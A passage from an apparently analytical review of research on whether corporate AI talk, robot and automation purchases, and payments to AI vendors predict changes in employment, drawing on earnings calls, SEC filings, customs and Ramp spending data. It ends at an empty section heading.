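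Weak sales could also explain the slowdown. Adopters' revenue growth fell by about 1.1 points a year after adoption, and revenue per employee barely changed. A company with weak sales might stop hiring and present AI to investors as part of its recovery plan, in which case AI would accompany the slowdown without causing it. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that they cannot rule out unobserved restructuring of this kind. They also warn that a mention of AI on a call is a signal from managers, not proof of adoption. Some firms in the comparison group probably use AI without talking about it, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

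Studies that identify adopters in other ways, such as Hampole and colleagues' work with résumés, have often found job growth. Rice and Guerrini cite similar results for US firms that invested in AI staff between 2010 and 2018 and for French firms between 2017 and 2020. Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that datasets capture different activities, such as inventing AI or using it, and building it in-house or outsourcing it, so they can lead to different conclusions.

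### Whether the effect began with ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini also estimated the effects separately for the periods before and after the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They found no significant change in adopters' employment growth before then and a slowdown of about 0.7 points a year afterwards. They read this as a sign that generative AI substitutes for labour more than earlier AI did.

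Two estimates can be statistically indistinguishable even when one is significant and the other is not. The table shows the estimates in percentage points a year, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move an estimate, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. The last column was calculated for this comparison and assumes that the errors in the two periods are independent.

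| Growth in | Before late 2022 | From late 2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.34 (0.42) | −0.69 (0.30) | −0.35 (0.52) |
| Revenue | −1.75 (0.70) | +0.73 (0.84) | +2.48 (1.09) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.44 (0.64) | +1.59 (0.87) | +3.03 (1.08) |

The change in the employment effect is about 0.7 standard errors from zero, so the data do not establish that AI began to slow job growth after ChatGPT. They are compatible with anything from a slowdown that grew by 1.4 points to one that shrank by 0.7 points. The estimates before and after ChatGPT come from the same pairs of firms, so their errors may be correlated, which could make the estimated change more precise. But the correlation would have to be about 0.93 for the change to be statistically significant.

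The March version divided firms by when they adopted AI and found a wider gap. Employment growth slowed by 0.5 points at firms that first reported AI use before 2023 and by 1.7 points at firms that first reported it later. The published p-values imply a difference of about 1.2 points with a standard error of roughly 0.7. This is borderline statistically significant, and the evidence may be a little stronger than these figures suggest because the two groups share comparison firms. That version counted a firm as an adopter from its first positive quarter, so its results are not directly comparable with the later ones.

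The evidence of a break is better for revenue. Relative to their partners, adopters' sales had been falling but then held roughly steady, and their revenue per employee went from falling to rising. AI may have started to make their staff more productive. But adopters include companies that sell AI products, and demand for those products rose after ChatGPT, which would increase revenue per employee even if staff worked the same way as before. Interest rates also rose and technology shares fell in 2022, and both could have affected adopters differently from other firms.

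The slowdown of 0.7 points a year would add up to about 2% over three years, which is more than executives expect. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues thought AI would reduce employment by a total of 0.7% over three years. But their survey included many firms that hardly use AI, so a bigger effect among adopters is plausible.

### Dilution and displacement in SEC filings

Companies write far more about AI in their filings than they used to. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examines how much of this text describes AI in actual use. The study covers 33,064 filings from 2017 to 2025 by companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at some point in those years. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. A passage counted as operational only if it identified an AI technology and its purpose, and showed that the company or one of its units was already using it. A statement that a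 company uses machine learning to route customer requests would qualify, but not a statement that it plans to build such a system.

| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 | 6.3-fold |
| Operational passages per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 | 3.3-fold |
| Operational share of AI passages | 25.76% | 13.45% | −12.31 points |

Karasan calls this pattern dilution. Reports of real use became more common, but other statements about AI increased faster. Under displacement, general talk would replace reports of use, so both the number and the share of those reports would fall. If operational passages had dropped from 7.55 to 5 per 100 filings while AI passages increased as they did, that would have been displacement. The distinction matters for detecting AI washing because displacement would suggest that companies were talking about AI instead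 of using it, whereas dilution would be expected if use and talk were both spreading.

About 89% of the additional text was not operational. Little of it described plans or pilot projects, and their shares did not grow. Most was general or uncertain, a category that includes standard risk warnings and comments on the market. A company's warning that AI may disrupt its industry gives investors almost no information about whether its own clerks use AI.

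Keyword counts would also have misled a forecaster about timing. AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings in 2023, while operational passages stayed at about nine. Operational passages then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Companies therefore started writing much more about AI roughly a year before they reported much more use of it, although a single episode cannot show that such a lag is typical.

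The classification behind these figures has weaknesses. The language model that sorted the passages missed 43% of the operational ones, so Karasan corrected its totals with a sample of 1,000 passages labelled by hand. One person labelled the first 200, and an AI-assisted review then changed 126 labels across 68 of those passages. Each passage carries several labels, so it is unclear how many passages moved into or out of the operational category. The records do not show whether AI also helped correct the other 800. No second person independently labelled the same passages, so nobody knows how often two careful readers would agree. The study's margin of error, which puts the fall in the operational share between 6 and 19 points, does not allow for mistakes in the final labels.

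These problems make the exact shares doubtful, but they are less likely to have created the decline, because the mistakes would have to differ between the two periods. The share also fell by about half in the model's uncorrected results, from 18.4% to 9.3%. Those results are only a partly independent check, because Karasan had used the same hand-labelled passages to refine the model's instructions. The study also counts passages, and a company may describe one AI system many times. The threefold rise in operational passages therefore does not mean that three times as many companies use AI.

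### Talk compared with investment

Several researchers have tested whether companies that talk about AI go on to invest in it. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared "AI talk" on earnings calls with "AI walk", the share of a company's jobs whose descriptions on employees' résumés mention AI. The sample was 721 US public companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to 2024. Companies that talked more about AI tended to have more AI staff later, probably because of lasting differences between companies, such as large ones doing more of both. But when a company talked about AI more than usual, its AI workforce did not grow over the next two years.

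A forecaster can still use companies' talk about AI to guess which ones have AI staff, but given Li's result, an increase in one company's talk is poor evidence that it will soon hire more. In a later version of the paper, Li redefined talk as plans for future in-house investment and again found no predictive power within firms.

Li also found evidence of why managers might exaggerate. Talk about AI was associated with short-term share price gains around earnings announcements, but AI staffing was not. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose chief executives had the most wealth tied to the share price increased their talk about AI much more than those whose chief executives had the least, but there was no clear difference in AI staffing between the two groups.

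Li's measure of investment leaves out AI that companies buy. An insurer that licenses an assistant and trains its clerks to use it might have no AI specialists. Its managers could truthfully describe the project on a call, and Li's method could count this as talk without investment. Li excluded sentences that mentioned outside partners, but managers do not always say who built a system. Ready-made tools have become easier to buy, which may partly explain why talk about AI has predicted AI staffing much less well since 2019 than it did before. To distinguish empty talk from talk about purchased AI, researchers would need records of what companies pay vendors.

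A Chinese study reached a similar result with different measures. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, followed about 2,300 listed firms outside finance and information technology from 2018 to mid-2025. They measured rhetoric by how often a firm used AI terms, and increased the score if a vision-language model classified the images in its reports and presentations as not supporting its claims. Their investment index combined patent quality, spending on software and data assets, and technical staff's share of pay.

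Firms with one standard deviation more AI rhetoric invested slightly more in the next quarter, by 0.05 standard deviations. Comparing each firm with itself over time, the figure was 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among firms short of finance, more rhetoric was followed by slightly less investment. The investment index covers general technology more than AI, so it could miss a real but narrow AI project.

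Wen and Guo also classified 12.4% of their observations as AI washing, meaning the firm was in the top 30% of its industry for rhetoric and then in the bottom half for investment. This figure is weaker evidence of deceit than it appears, because about 15% of observations would meet both conditions by chance if rhetoric and investment were unrelated (0.30 × 0.50).

Among the biggest companies, positive talk about AI does accompany higher spending. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) used earnings calls to identify US public firms that were positive about AI. They found that growth in capital spending and research funding came entirely from the largest of these firms. Much of that money pays for AI infrastructure, so it is better evidence of confidence in AI than of future changes in these companies' own staffing.

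### Which sentences carry information

Forecasters can get more from these texts by counting only certain kinds of statement, starting with those about gains already made rather than expected. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to sort about 911,000 sentences about productivity from 490,000 US earnings calls. In the last quarter of 2025, 15.6% of these sentences also mentioned AI, up from 1.5% three years earlier, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. But about 95% of the AI sentences were about future gains, compared with roughly three quarters of the others. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 productivity sentences described an AI gain the company already had.

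The tone was just as uniform, with about 95% of the AI sentences describing productivity as rising, compared with 75% of the rest. Because nearly every company expresses this optimism, outsiders can't use it to tell companies apart. Meanwhile, a measure of US productivity that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment grew by only 0.07% in the year to March 2026.

Companies' statements about the present are more useful than their forecasts, though forecasts have some value. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* reports that firms that made a weak claim about their own AI were more likely to make a well-supported one later. But 77% of the firms with a well-supported claim had made no weak one first, so an analyst who relied on weak claims as an early sign would miss most of these firms.

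Specific statements also seem to be more informative than general ones. Rice and Guerrini repeated their analysis using only sentences that their model had classified with high confidence. Under the simpler of their two methods, employment growth slowed by 1.4 points with all positive sentences, 1.5 with a confidence score of at least 80, and 2.7 with at least 90. They attribute the increase to fewer misclassified firms, but this would explain all of it only if almost half of the original adopters were misclassified. Revenue growth in the strictest group also fell by four points, twice as much as in the full sample, so weak sales could account for some of the larger effect on jobs.

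A study by Larridin, a company that scores other firms' use of AI, linked detailed AI disclosures to faster revenue growth, according to Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different*. This supports counting specific statements about AI, but it does not show whether employment will rise or fall.

Repeated mentions also help identify adopters. In the March version of their study, Rice and Guerrini found a slowdown of 1.1 points when they counted a firm as an adopter after one positive quarter, and 1.9 points when they required two in a row. A manager may mention a pilot once because an analyst asked about it, but a project that comes up quarter after quarter has probably survived. Repetition is weaker evidence in filings, because companies often copy the same risk warning from one report to the next.

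The case for also giving more weight to statements about internal use rests, for now, more on economic reasoning than on data. AI that a company's own staff use can directly change how many of them it needs. Rice and Guerrini found that internal use had become more common since ChatGPT, but their March estimates do not show a larger effect from it. Employment growth slowed by 0.9 points at firms that reported only internal uses, and by 1.3 points at firms that reported only AI products and at firms that reported both. The differences were not statistically significant. This was a weak test, because the model that sorted these uses was right only 68% of the time and the hand-labelled sample contained just 24 internal examples.

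Even a well-designed text measure may not be enough to forecast what a particular company will do. In *What Corporate AI Text Measures*, the text classification fitted AI patenting better than keywords did among the firms used to build the model, but it did not improve predictions for other firms. One response is to combine text with records of what companies do. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) describes a system that compares Chinese companies' AI claims with their patents, job postings and procurement records. The system outperformed the best text-only alternative by 17 percentage points at identifying AI washing, but it also analysed images and video, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from those records.

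## What purchases of robots and other machines predicted

A purchase record shows that a firm acquired a technology, which its statements about AI often do not. Economists used such records to study industrial robots and other machines years before companies could buy generative AI. They found that firms that bought the machines tended to add jobs, while their competitors and some groups of workers ended up worse off.

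### Why robots were traceable

Robots have their own product code in customs records. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) used it to find French manufacturers that imported robots between 2010 and 2015. The customs data had gaps because firms had to report purchases from other EU countries only if their imports of equipment and materials from the EU reached €460,000 a year, roughly the price of four or five robots. The paper therefore also used robot suppliers' client lists, a government survey, and tax files showing which smaller firms had claimed a special allowance for robots. In all, it found 598 robot buyers among 55,390 firms.

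Companies also record machines as capital assets in their accounts. *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022) used French manufacturers' balance sheets to measure how much industrial equipment each one owned.

AI is harder to trace with either method. A company that subscribes to an AI assistant or rents computing time is buying a service, so no goods pass through customs. The company usually records the cost under operating expenses with other software, and a cloud provider's bill may not separate AI from ordinary data storage. The balance-sheet category that Aghion and colleagues used excludes even office computers.

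Dutch data show how much automation spending import records can miss. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) uses an annual survey in which selected firms must report what they pay outside specialists for automation services, from warehouse systems to automated customer service. The table compares this spending with the same firms' imports of automated machines, both as an average percentage of total costs.

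| Sector | Automation spending | Automation imports |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Wholesale and retail | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Administrative and support services | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Information and communication | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The sectors that spent the largest share of their costs on automation imported almost no automated machines. These sectors also do much of the office work that AI can now automate, so a forecaster who relied on customs data would miss the firms most relevant to AI automation.

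### Growth at the buyer and losses at its competitors

Over the five years, the French robot buyers' employment, measured in hours worked, grew by 10.9% relative to similar firms in the same industry and area. Their value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in inputs, grew by 20%. The share of value added that went to workers fell by 4.3 percentage points. Some of the job growth may be due to selection, since firms that were going to grow anyway may have been more likely to buy robots.

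Competitors of firms that bought robots shrank. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo measured how far each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot buyers. When the buyers' share of a firm's markets was ten percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5%. Robots lowered the buyers' costs, and the exporters among them appear to have cut their prices, so they could win customers from other firms, which economists call business stealing.

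A firm that buys a robot can add jobs while its industry loses them. Suppose four firms employ 100 people each, and each makes 100 parts a month. One buys a robot, lowers its price and takes over orders for 15 parts a month that had gone to the other three. It now makes 115 parts with 110 people. The others still need one person for each part, so they cut 15 jobs between them. The industry has lost five jobs overall, even though the buyer added ten.

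For French manufacturing, the researchers estimated that the buyers' growth added 0.7% to employment and their competitors' losses subtracted 3.9%, a net fall of 3.2%. With broader industry controls, the net fall was about 1.2%. If the errors in the two parts of the main estimate are independent, the net figure is a little under two standard errors from zero. Comparisons between whole industries also gave estimated losses, of 1.4% to 2.9%, but none was statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence that competitors shrank is therefore stronger than the evidence that total employment in these industries fell. The calculation leaves out any jobs that cheaper manufactured goods created in other industries.

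*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found the same pattern in the Netherlands, using data from 2009 to 2020. The study counted a firm as an adopter once it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots. Hours worked at adopters rose by 4.3% relative to comparable firms. At firms without robots, hours fell by 6% for each standard deviation increase in robot adoption by their competitors.

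### Why another French study found job gains

Aghion and colleagues found more favourable results in French manufacturing from 1995 to 2017. Employment grew, even among unskilled industrial workers, after firms invested in industrial equipment.

A test of whether the investment caused the growth used firms that imported automated machines. Some of these firms had suppliers that later became more productive, which gave the firms better or cheaper machines for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. A 10% increase in automation for this reason raised a firm's employment by about 3.7%. Competitors again lost jobs, but when a whole industry automated by 10% more, employment in that industry rose by about 9%. More than a third of that gain depended on firms entering or leaving the industry.

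Investment raised an industry's total employment only where imports were a strong source of competition. It had no significant effect in industries with less foreign competition. Aghion and colleagues infer that French firms facing strong import competition took business largely from foreign rivals. If 12 of the 15 jobs lost in the example above had been abroad, employment in the buyer's own country would have risen by seven.

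The two French studies may disagree because they measured different purchases. Foreign competition may help explain why studies of different countries disagree, but it is a less likely explanation here because both studies cover France in overlapping years. Robots make up less than 0.3% of equipment spending, according to an estimate that Aghion and colleagues cite. Other industrial equipment may expand a factory's capacity without taking over anyone's tasks. Even Aghion and colleagues' narrower measure of automation includes better versions of machines that firms already had. A faster welding machine, for example, does not replace a welder if an older machine already took over the work. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement, because the estimated industry-wide loss from robots is so uncertain.

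The gains may extend beyond the factories. In *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) found that employment and wages rose in French commuting zones with more of this investment.

### What happened to existing staff

Workers can fare badly when their company automates their tasks, even if the company is growing. Bessen and colleagues followed such workers at Dutch firms in all private sectors except finance from 2000 to 2016. They dated each firm's main automation project by finding a spike, a year when automation costs were at least three times their usual share of total costs. Of the 35,567 firms, 10,422 had at least one spike.

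Firms with a spike added staff about two percentage points a year faster than firms without one. But among firms that automated, employment grew more slowly after the spike and even began to fall. The first comparison mostly reflects which firms automate, so the second is a better guide to what happened when they did.

To isolate automation's effect on workers, the study compared people at firms that had just automated with people at firms that would do so at least five years later. It included only workers who had been with their employer for at least three years, and matched them by sector and past pay. Because both groups worked for firms that automated at some point, the comparison avoids much of the bias that comes from differences between firms that automate and firms that never do.

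Four years after the spike, workers at the automating firms were leaving at a rate of 12.5%, compared with 8.8% in the other group. Their annual earnings were 1% lower in the year of the spike and 3% lower four years later. Over the five years they lost about 10% of a year's pay, or roughly €4,000, and benefits replaced only about 15% of that loss. The version published in 2025 puts the loss at 9%. Most of the loss came from time out of work, and those who had jobs earned about as much per day as before. There was no sudden mass layoff, so a forecaster watching only for layoff announcements would have missed most of the departures.

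Firms' investments in computers caused no such losses, so the effect depended on the technology. It also depended on whether the buyer was a multinational. Roesch (2024), in *Post-Automation Workforce Dynamics in (Non-)Multinationals*, found that automation spikes in the Netherlands led to a separation rate of 24% at multinationals and 11% at domestic firms. But workers who stayed gained 2% in wages at multinationals and lost 1.4% at domestic firms.

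The survey data could not show which occupations lost most, but Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen had data on occupations. They found that robots reduced wages by about 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could most easily take over, and raised them by 3.4% for others. When they followed the same individuals over time, the loss shrank to 1% and the gain to 1.5%. Much of the original difference arose because firms that bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots could not do.

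### The young people whom German factories did not hire

In Germany, existing factory workers who were more exposed to robots were more likely to keep their jobs. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied 402 local labour markets from 1994 to 2014. They did not know which firms had bought robots, so they divided the national increase in robots in each industry among regions according to where that industry's workers were. A region with many car workers, for example, had a high predicted exposure to robots. To separate the effect of the technology from that of local demand, they used robot adoption in the same industries in other rich countries as an instrument.

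Each additional robot reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs and added about two jobs outside manufacturing. The added jobs were mainly in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security. The effect on total employment was indistinguishable from zero.

People who worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to be at the same plant 20 years later if they lived in a region predicted to have more robots. Most of this increase came from people who had changed occupation within the plant, often to better-paid work. The effect was twice as large in regions with high union membership as in those with low membership, which suggests that some employers kept staff because dismissing them was difficult. Workers who left their plant had more trouble finding another manufacturing job.

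Manufacturing employment fell largely because fewer newcomers joined. People who first entered the labour market after 1994 account for just over half of the net fall. The estimate for this group is suggestive but not conclusive, at about 1.8 standard errors from zero by the study's more cautious method. Many of these young people started their careers in services instead, and more of them went to university. Dauth and colleagues think young people may even have gained overall.

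The study assumes that robots spread evenly within each industry, so it cannot show whether the plants that bought robots were the ones that stopped hiring. Deng, Mueller and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to industry-level robot studies in general. To tell whether the buyers stopped hiring, researchers need data on both purchases and hiring at the same firm.

### Applying the results to AI

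Raymond and Dillon have such data for an AI coding assistant. They see the results as closer to Germany's than to the Netherlands', because firms hired fewer junior staff but did not lose more of their existing staff. Some of the people these firms would otherwise have hired will have found work elsewhere, as many young Germans did, so a fall in hiring at firms that buy the technology does not measure the fall in total employment.

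Companies that pay for AI have also tended to grow, but the robot studies show why a forecaster shouldn't add up those gains to predict total employment. Raymond and Dillon warn that AI could have a worse effect on the whole market than on the companies that buy it, because the buyers may take business from their competitors. An analyst can check for this by also following those competitors, particularly the ones that sell to the same customers.

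Business stealing may matter less for AI than it did for robots, because it depends on having an advantage that competitors lack. Only about 1% of the French manufacturers bought robots, whereas many rivals can subscribe to the same AI assistant. But less business stealing would not necessarily protect jobs. If all four firms in the example bought the robot and lower prices didn't bring in more orders, each would need only about 96 people, and the industry would lose 17 jobs instead of five.

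AI purchases are also harder to date. The Dutch method works because a large automation project tends to be costly and difficult to reverse, so it produces a clear spike in spending. With AI, a company can start with a few licences, add more each month and cancel them if they disappoint. Its annual accounts may show only a gradual increase, with no clear date for comparing staffing before and after. Researchers therefore need monthly payment records or the vendor's licence data to tell when a firm began using AI.

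## Payments to AI vendors, and what happened to staff and freelancers

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, has monthly records of which customers pay AI vendors and how much. Its economists have used these records to study freelancers and employees, and the results appear to conflict. Firms that bought freelance work before ChatGPT's release later spent much less on it and began paying for AI over the same period. But firms that spent the most on AI per employee then added staff faster than similar firms that had not yet bought AI.

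Ramp has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for managing business spending, including a product that tracks what companies pay for AI. Both results make AI look worth buying.

### How payment records identify AI spending

A payment to OpenAI or Anthropic is easy to recognise as AI spending from the merchant's name, but a payment to Google could be for AI, advertising or file storage. Ramp therefore also uses software to read the individual items on receipts and bills that its customers upload. In the records behind Stevens's *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), the freelance study by Ramp's director of applied science, about two thirds of all spending went by bank transfer, so card payments alone would leave out most of the money.

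Payment records miss free tools, employees' personal accounts and AI bundled with other software, such as Google's Gemini, which many firms get with their office subscription. Ramp also can't see payments that a firm makes to AI vendors through another bank.

Ramp's monthly index counts a firm as an adopter if it pays anything for AI that month, so a 300-person company with a single $20 subscription qualifies. The amount a firm pays is therefore more informative than whether it pays. In October 2026 the median paying firm spent $16.32 per employee, while the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

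Ramp can now also break down AI spending by department. Engineering accounted for 72% of classified AI spending in October, and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian suspects that companies are deploying customer-service chatbots. The breakdown could help a forecaster decide which jobs to watch, though it is too early to know whether the spending will affect employment in those departments.

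### Why estimates of AI adoption range from 18% to 78%

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared three surveys that gave very different rates of AI adoption at about the same time. The table adds the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, Ramp's index, an employment-weighted version of the Census Bureau's figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and an estimate from JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026). JPMorganChase searched the bank records of 4.6 million small firms for payments to more than 500 AI tools.

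| Source | What it measures | Rate around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | Small firms that have ever paid for AI | 17.7% |
| Census Bureau survey | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Share of workers at such firms | 32% |
| Household survey | Workers who use generative AI in their job | 41% |
| Ramp | Customers that paid for AI that month | 46.6% |
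| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries whose executives report using AI | 69% |
| Atlanta Fed executive survey | Share of workers at firms that use AI | 78% |

Part of the gap comes from how each survey counts large firms. In the United States, firms with at least 250 staff make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. Suppose 99 firms have ten staff each and one has 1,000. If the large firm and 15 of the small ones use AI, 16% of firms use it, but those firms employ 58% of the workers.

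Weighting cannot explain the whole gap, because it raises the Census rate only from 18% to 32%. The question's wording also matters. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. Some firms that used AI for accounting or hiring answered no, and others didn't think they produced goods or services at all. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* notes that the measured rate nearly doubled after the Bureau broadened the question to any business function. Executives may also know more about AI use across their firm than whoever fills in the Census form. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI because it makes them look efficient.

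Which firms are counted matters as much as whether the data come from surveys or payments. Ramp and JPMorganChase both count payments, but the share of firms paying for AI is more than twice as high in Ramp's data, even though JPMorganChase includes any firm that has ever paid. Many of the small firms in the bank's data have no employees, but the rate was only 26.1% even among those with employees. Ramp acknowledges in its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) that its customers are more "tech-forward" than typical US businesses.

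By September 2026 Ramp's rate had reached 55.9%. The summary of the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents this as the share of all businesses, but it covers only Ramp's customers. The Census rate was 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Ramp's records are better suited to showing when a particular firm began paying for AI and how much it paid, the information needed for Ramp's two employment studies.

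### Freelance spending since ChatGPT

Freelancers are a good place to look first for labour substitution, because a company can stop buying freelance work without paying severance or involving its human resources department. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* adds that freelancers tend to sell well-defined tasks, such as a blog post or a logo, which language models can often do. If AI replaces this work before it replaces employees, a fall in freelance spending could be an early sign that hiring will fall.

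Stevens followed firms that bought work through Upwork, Fiverr or five similar online marketplaces in each of the first two quarters of 2022. From late 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

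The totals do not show that AI spending replaced marketplace spending. AI's share rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so most of the AI spending probably had some other purpose. Marketplace spending also didn't start falling until 2024, which suggests that much of the earlier drop in its share came from growth in the firms' other spending.

Stevens used difference-in-differences to compare firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them little. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had cut the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users, and had raised AI's share by 0.8 points more. He estimates that the heaviest users added $0.03 of AI spending for every $1 they cut from freelance spending, which he describes as a 20- to 25-fold cost saving.

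These figures do not agree. A ratio of $0.03 would mean a 33-fold saving, while dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, or a 19-fold saving. In the next most reliant group, the estimate was $0.30, which implies only a threefold saving. That estimate was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure lies between $0.03 and $0.30. He also notes that the data omit other costs of using AI, such as the engineers who set it up.

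### How much freelance spending would have fallen anyway

Stevens's sample consists of firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, so some decline was almost inevitable. A company that hired a designer for a new website, for example, may have stopped because the website was finished. If 20% of clients stopped each year and did not return, 49% would have stopped after three years (1 − 0.8³), even if new clients outside the sample had replaced them and the freelance market had not shrunk.

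Comparing heavy users with light users does not solve this problem, because the heavy users spent more on freelancers to begin with, so their spending could fall further. Their freelance spending was also significantly higher in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so it may already have been declining before ChatGPT. Stevens notes this possible trend but argues that the later drop was much larger and lasted longer.

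Measuring AI spending as a share of total spending can also exaggerate a shift towards AI. Suppose a firm spends $20,000 a quarter, including $15,000 on freelancers and $100 on AI, so AI's share is 0.5%. If the firm drops the freelancers and changes nothing else, AI's share rises to 2%, although the firm still spends only $100 on it. Some of the apparent shift towards AI could therefore reflect cuts to other spending. Using dollar amounts instead of shares would avoid this.

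It is also unclear which firms the $0.03 describes. Stevens says he divided firms into quartiles, which should each contain a quarter of the firms, but he defines the top group as firms that spent at least 75% of their budget on freelancers. Freelancers received only 0.66% of total spending, so it seems unlikely that a quarter of the firms met that threshold unless those firms were tiny. If the group contains only a few unusual firms, its result may not apply to ordinary companies.

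The study also dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022 and counts everything from July 2022 onwards as after the release. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The error makes little difference to estimates for 2025, but ChatGPT cannot have caused any change in the summer and early autumn of 2022.

Comparing types of freelance work provides better evidence. Earlier research that Stevens reviews found that demand for writing and translation on freelance platforms fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or rose. Ordinary turnover among clients would not reduce demand for writing and translation in particular. AI has therefore probably replaced some freelance work, but Ramp's data do not give a reliable estimate of how much it replaced or how much money that saved.

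Marketplaces are also only part of the market for contractors. A reader of Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution*, the newsletter version of Ramp's article, commented that most companies they knew had hired more contractors directly because of pressure to keep headcount low. This is an anecdote, but it shows how spending data could mislead. A fall in spending on Upwork may mean a firm has moved its best freelancers to direct contracts, and a rise in contractor spending may accompany a hiring freeze. A forecaster would need to track payments to all contractors, ideally by type of work.

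### Employment at firms that began paying for AI

The second study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), linked Ramp's payment data to monthly headcounts that Revelio Labs estimates from online professional profiles. The sample contained 21,559 US firms that each had at least five staff and spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp. The data run from January 2021 to February 2026.

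Their test for adoption is stricter than the one in Ramp's monthly index. A firm counts as adopting AI in month G, the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on AI. This excludes one-off experiments. A firm that qualifies remains an adopter even if it later stops paying.

They then measured how intensively each adopter spent:

S = (A₀ + A₁ + A₂) / (3 × H)

Here S is a firm's average monthly AI spending per employee. A₀, A₁ and A₂ are its AI spending in month G and the two months after it, and H is its headcount in the month before G. A firm with 20 staff that spends $500, $600 and $700 over those months has an S of $30. Firms in the top third by S are heavy spenders, and the rest are light spenders.

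| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount before adoption | 103.9 | 193.4 | 26.7 |
| Average monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Median headcount growth in the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Average salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Effect on headcount | – | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
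| Effect on entry-level headcount | – | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |

To estimate the effects in the last two rows, the researchers compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that had not yet adopted AI but did so later. Light spenders showed no gain in headcount relative to these later adopters. They appeared to gain 6.5% relative to firms that never adopted, but they had already been growing faster than those firms before they bought AI.

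The 10.2% is an average over the two years after adoption. The gap was close to zero at first and grew to about 7% after six months, 21% after a year and 57% after two years, although the last figure is based on fewer firms and is imprecise. Headcount grew in sales, administration, engineering and customer service, so the gains were not limited to jobs that AI can't do.

*We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) summarises the result as 10.2% growth at firms that adopt AI, then adds that heavy spenders account for all of that growth. A simple average across all adopters would be about 2.6%.

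The result for light spenders is also too imprecise to show that nothing changed. The standard error is 1.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3.7% to a rise of 2.6%. The study could not have detected a reduction as small as the 0.7% that executives told Yotzov and colleagues they expected.

Light spenders matter more for total employment because they employ about 17 times as many people as heavy spenders. If the estimates applied equally to firms of every size, heavy spenders would have gained about 4,500 jobs, and light spenders, with an estimated fall of 0.6%, would have lost about 4,600. The loss at light spenders may be zero, but a loss of that size would offset the whole gain at heavy spenders, so we can learn little about total employment from the headline figure.

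Entry-level workers' share of staff fell by about half a percentage point at light spenders, or roughly one person in a firm of 193, and rose by 1.15 points at heavy spenders. Both changes are statistically significant, but the researchers tested dozens of outcomes and would expect some to be significant by chance.

### What $900 a month could have paid for

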